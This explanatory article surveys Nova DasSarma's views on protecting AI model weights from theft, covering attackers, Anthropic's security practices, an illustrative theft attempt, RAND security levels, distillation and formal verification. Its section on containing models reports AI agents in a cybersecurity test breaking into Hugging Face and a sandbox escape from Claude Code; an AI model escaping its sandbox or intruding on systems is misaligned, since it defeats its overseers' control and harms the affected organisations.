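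Rob Wiblin asked whether companies should avoid training models that would be disastrous if they leaked. DasSarma agreed that poor security was a reason not to train them, but called such models "very alluring" to build and so wanted to develop defences anyway. If defenders notice an attack in progress, they can keep the model contained for longer.

That answer depends on whether delaying a theft is worth much. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that delay is valuable in an interview excerpted in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). If a state needs extra months to steal a model, the developer may have a better one by then. Wiblin objected that even a billion dollars would be a small price for China, and Karnofsky replied that difficult operations often go wrong. Delay is less useful if the older model can already do serious harm.

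80,000 Hours reissued DasSarma's interview in January 2025 and included four excerpts from it in that compilation in March. Both releases reuse the 2022 recording, so they don't show whether DasSarma's views had changed.

### Who might steal a model

DasSarma was concerned about individuals (including a company's own staff), criminals who want money, and states. To limit the risk from insiders, DasSarma recommended background checks and keeping the organisation small. Criminals might sell what they steal, or encrypt a company's data and demand a ransom.

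States can afford to look for zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't know about yet. DasSarma described an attack on iPhones that worked without the owner clicking on anything. The attackers had built a working computer out of the instructions for unpacking an image. A company could protect itself by keeping anything important off its employees' phones, or by having no phones, but DasSarma thought few organisations would manage either. States can also employ many attackers. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives an estimate from interviewees who had worked in intelligence that China directly employs more than 100,000.

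DasSarma said that in some countries there isn't much difference between criminals and the state. AI has since also made it harder to sort attackers by skill. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) reports a warning that one person with AI can do what used to take a government team.

Every extra attacker a company defends against makes its systems harder to use. "The most secure system is the one that you never turn on," DasSarma said. They described the sealed buildings where the US military develops secret software. Guards check everyone's badge, and nobody brings in a device or takes out any code. The developers can't look things up online, so someone has to bring in copies of the documentation and software packages they need without also introducing a flaw.

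An AI company that sells its model over the internet can't work entirely like that. DasSarma suggested keeping most of the system in a protected area and passing messages through a small gatekeeper program. Even partial versions are expensive. Ladish guessed that defending against the best state attackers would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) also warned in December that stronger security could be very costly for OpenAI and Anthropic.

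### What Anthropic did and what DasSarma advised

DasSarma described only a few of Anthropic's own measures. The company gave staff work computers that it controlled. It also had no trusted network, meaning an office network that gives anyone connected to it access to shared files. Instead, staff had to prove who they were at every step. Anthropic began during the pandemic with people working from home, so it had no shared office network.

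Anthropic also used single sign-on, which lets people reach many services through one company account instead of a separate password for each. It had also worked on better sandboxes for code written by AI models. DasSarma described most of this as things "we" did, so their own share is unclear.

Their other advice was for organisations in general:

- Let very few people read the model weights directly.
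- Set up alerts for unusual access. If everyone works in San Francisco, someone opening files from Omaha should trigger one.
- Encrypt old copies of a model and move them to cold storage, where retrieving a file takes hours and can set off an alarm.
- Use hardware keys, small devices that prove a person's identity when they log in, and keep a spare somewhere safe.

DasSarma also helped write the guide *Security recommendations for new organizations*. They didn't say how much of the general advice Anthropic was already following.

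The first two recommendations work better together. Suppose 1,000 people each read the weights 50 times a day, and the alert system flags one harmless access in 1,000. The security team gets 50 false alarms a day and will probably start ignoring them. If only 20 people have access, the team gets one false alarm a day and can investigate it properly.

### Following one attempted theft

DasSarma gave the example of someone who orders a toy shark online and gets an infected Word document from the seller. If a company has all of these measures and an employee opens such a file on their own laptop, the thief still has to find a way onto the work computer.

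The thief then tries a fake login page. With single sign-on, the employee has only one important work password, but a thief who gets it could reach many services. A hardware key prevents this attack because its response is valid only for the real site. A six-digit code from a phone is weaker because the fake page can pass it to the real site before it expires.

Next, the thief gets onto the office wifi by deceiving a guard. DasSarma pointed out that attackers often don't need to fool anyone important. The thief still has to log in to each service as someone with permission to use it, whereas on a trusted network, getting onto the wifi might have been enough to open shared files.

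A theft is harder to stop if the thief takes control of an employee's work computer while the employee is logged in. The thief may then pass the identity checks on both the person and the machine. Limited access still helps, because most employees can't open the weights, and trying to open them may set off an alert. Old copies of the model are in cold storage, which gives the security team several hours to respond.

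But the company can't put the current model in cold storage while customers are using it. If the thief deceives one of the few people who work with those weights, and that person copies them from their usual desk at their usual time, every measure on the list may fail. DasSarma thought social attacks like this worked best. In Filan (2024), *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Ladish recommends arranging permissions so that no single person can take the weights, which forces the thief to compromise several people.

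He also suggests a physical limit on how much data can leave the machines. A limit of 10 megabits per second would allow about 200,000 words of text every second. At that speed, a two-gigabyte model would take 27 minutes to copy, and a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take more than 18 days. DasSarma's point about small files is therefore weaker for very large models, though a thief can compress the weights first. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that Anthropic restricted outbound traffic in 2025 but doesn't connect DasSarma with the change.

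### Keeping models from getting out

DasSarma thought many of the same methods could also contain an AI model that might itself do harm. Researchers often test a model's programming ability by running the code it writes and checking the results. Salesforce had released a code-writing model the day before the interview, and DasSarma worried that the standard environment for testing such models had weak sandboxing. DasSarma didn't want a new model "running arbitrary code with access to the network".

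This was a reasonable worry. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR (August 2026) investigated the break-in.

The Stack reports that the security researcher Elad Beber found bugs in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that let him read sensitive files and escape its sandbox. A capable model might find a similar way out.

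### Who else built Anthropic's security

Ladish recalls that at one point in 2022 he and Ben Mann were the only members of Anthropic's security team, and both were part-time. DasSarma's systems job also covered security, so people outside the team probably did some of the security work. DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that "you can't do systems without thinking about security". Anthropic was also trying to hire security engineers.

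Jason Clinton joined from Google in April 2023 as Anthropic's first chief information security officer. According to a Databricks conference profile, his responsibilities included detecting attacks, security engineering and physical security, which DasSarma had expected to become more important. By February 2024 his team had a few dozen people and was due to double. Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* reports that Vitaly Gudanets later took over as chief information security officer and Clinton became his deputy.

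Anthropic introduced its formal security standards after Clinton arrived. DasSarma may have helped implement the standards, since their team runs the clusters, but there is no public evidence of what DasSarma contributed.

### Would someone still steal it?

DasSarma said in 2022 that "if we were to produce AGI in our kitchen, it would be stolen". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can learn and do a wide range of tasks, roughly as people can. DasSarma was more hopeful about the longer term, because engineers would have time to build more secure systems.

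In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which included security measures that it said were meant to prevent the theft of model weights. The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, as well as state programmes that attack many targets with known methods. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that develop new methods to attack Anthropic in particular.

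Anthropic still called those attackers "out of scope" in its August 2026 risk report, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The company said that neither its own security nor any other leading developer's was good enough for models at least as capable as Opus 4.

The main outside measure of AI companies' security is a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute. Level 3 should stop a capable criminal group such as Lapsus$, which hacked Nvidia. Level 4 should stop most moderately resourced attacks by states, and level 5 is meant to stop a top state that badly wants a particular company's secrets. In early 2024 Ladish guessed that most AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Faisal adds that the newspaper's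 sources were two people familiar with the matter, and that Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to its internal systems.

Even if the assessments are a level too low, DasSarma's judgement still looks right about a determined attack by one of the most capable states. It looks too pessimistic about attacks by most criminals. But attackers have also improved since 2022, so a company can spend much more on defence without moving far up the scale.

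Actual thefts are a poor test of the prediction, because the victims may never find out. In 2022, DasSarma couldn't think of a model that had been stolen. The following year someone leaked the weights of LLaMA 1, which Meta had given to researchers, and within weeks anyone could download them. That leak had more to do with trusting too many people than with hacking. Ladish expected that states had already stolen weights from AI companies, since victims don't notice most state attacks.

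Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Vicens and Baptista (2026), in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, report that Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of trying to extract Claude's capabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says one illicit distillation case involved its most advanced class of models. Cold storage and hardware keys don't prevent distillation, because a competitor can question the model while appearing to be a customer.

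### Proving that software is secure

DasSarma's longer-term hope was formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says. Such a proof can cover all possible inputs at once, which ordinary testing can't. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer testing a trillion of them a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to finish.

Proofs get much harder as programs grow. DasSarma suggested dividing a program into parts, proving each one, and then proving that they work together. Researchers had already done this kind of work for microkernels, which are very small operating system cores. A program that controls access to the weights would be another good candidate, because it can be small and does only one thing.

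A proof would still not stop a deceived employee from copying the weights, because even a perfectly verified program will let authorised staff copy them if its specification allows it. The proof also doesn't cover hardware flaws unless someone has included the hardware in it.

DasSarma thought formal verification would need significant advances before most programmers used it, and hoped machine learning would help. AI systems have since become good at writing long proofs that a computer can check, so that part of the hope looks more realistic. But the measures Anthropic has described to protect its model weights, such as limits on outbound traffic, are conventional.

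### Does AI help attackers or defenders?

DasSarma guessed that machine learning would make security better overall, though they called this a "hard question", because security researchers would have better tools and AI could inspect network traffic for signs of theft. They also expected "growing pains".

These growing pains were visible in 2026. In April, Anthropic warned in *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) that AI was changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. It had just started Project Glasswing to use one of its strongest models for defence. In August, more than 100 signatories said there was a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. The next month, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a suspected Russia-linked spying campaign against Ukraine that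 used Claude.

Another case from September supports both sides of the argument. CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, used an Anthropic model to get into OpenAI's systems. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, writes that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, which companies run to find and fix flaws before criminals use them. A criminal with the same model might have found the same way in.

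So far AI seems to have helped attackers at least as much as DasSarma expected, though it's too early to say whether attackers or defenders will eventually benefit more. A lot depends on how quickly people install fixes. Defenders have to update every machine without breaking anything, because an attacker needs only one that is unpatched. DasSarma knew from experience that this could take months. DasSarma wanted more software makers to copy the developers of Linux, who add security fixes to older versions so that users don't have to upgrade everything else too. DasSarma thought grants could pay for this work on widely used open-source projects, whose maintainers often have little other reason to do it.
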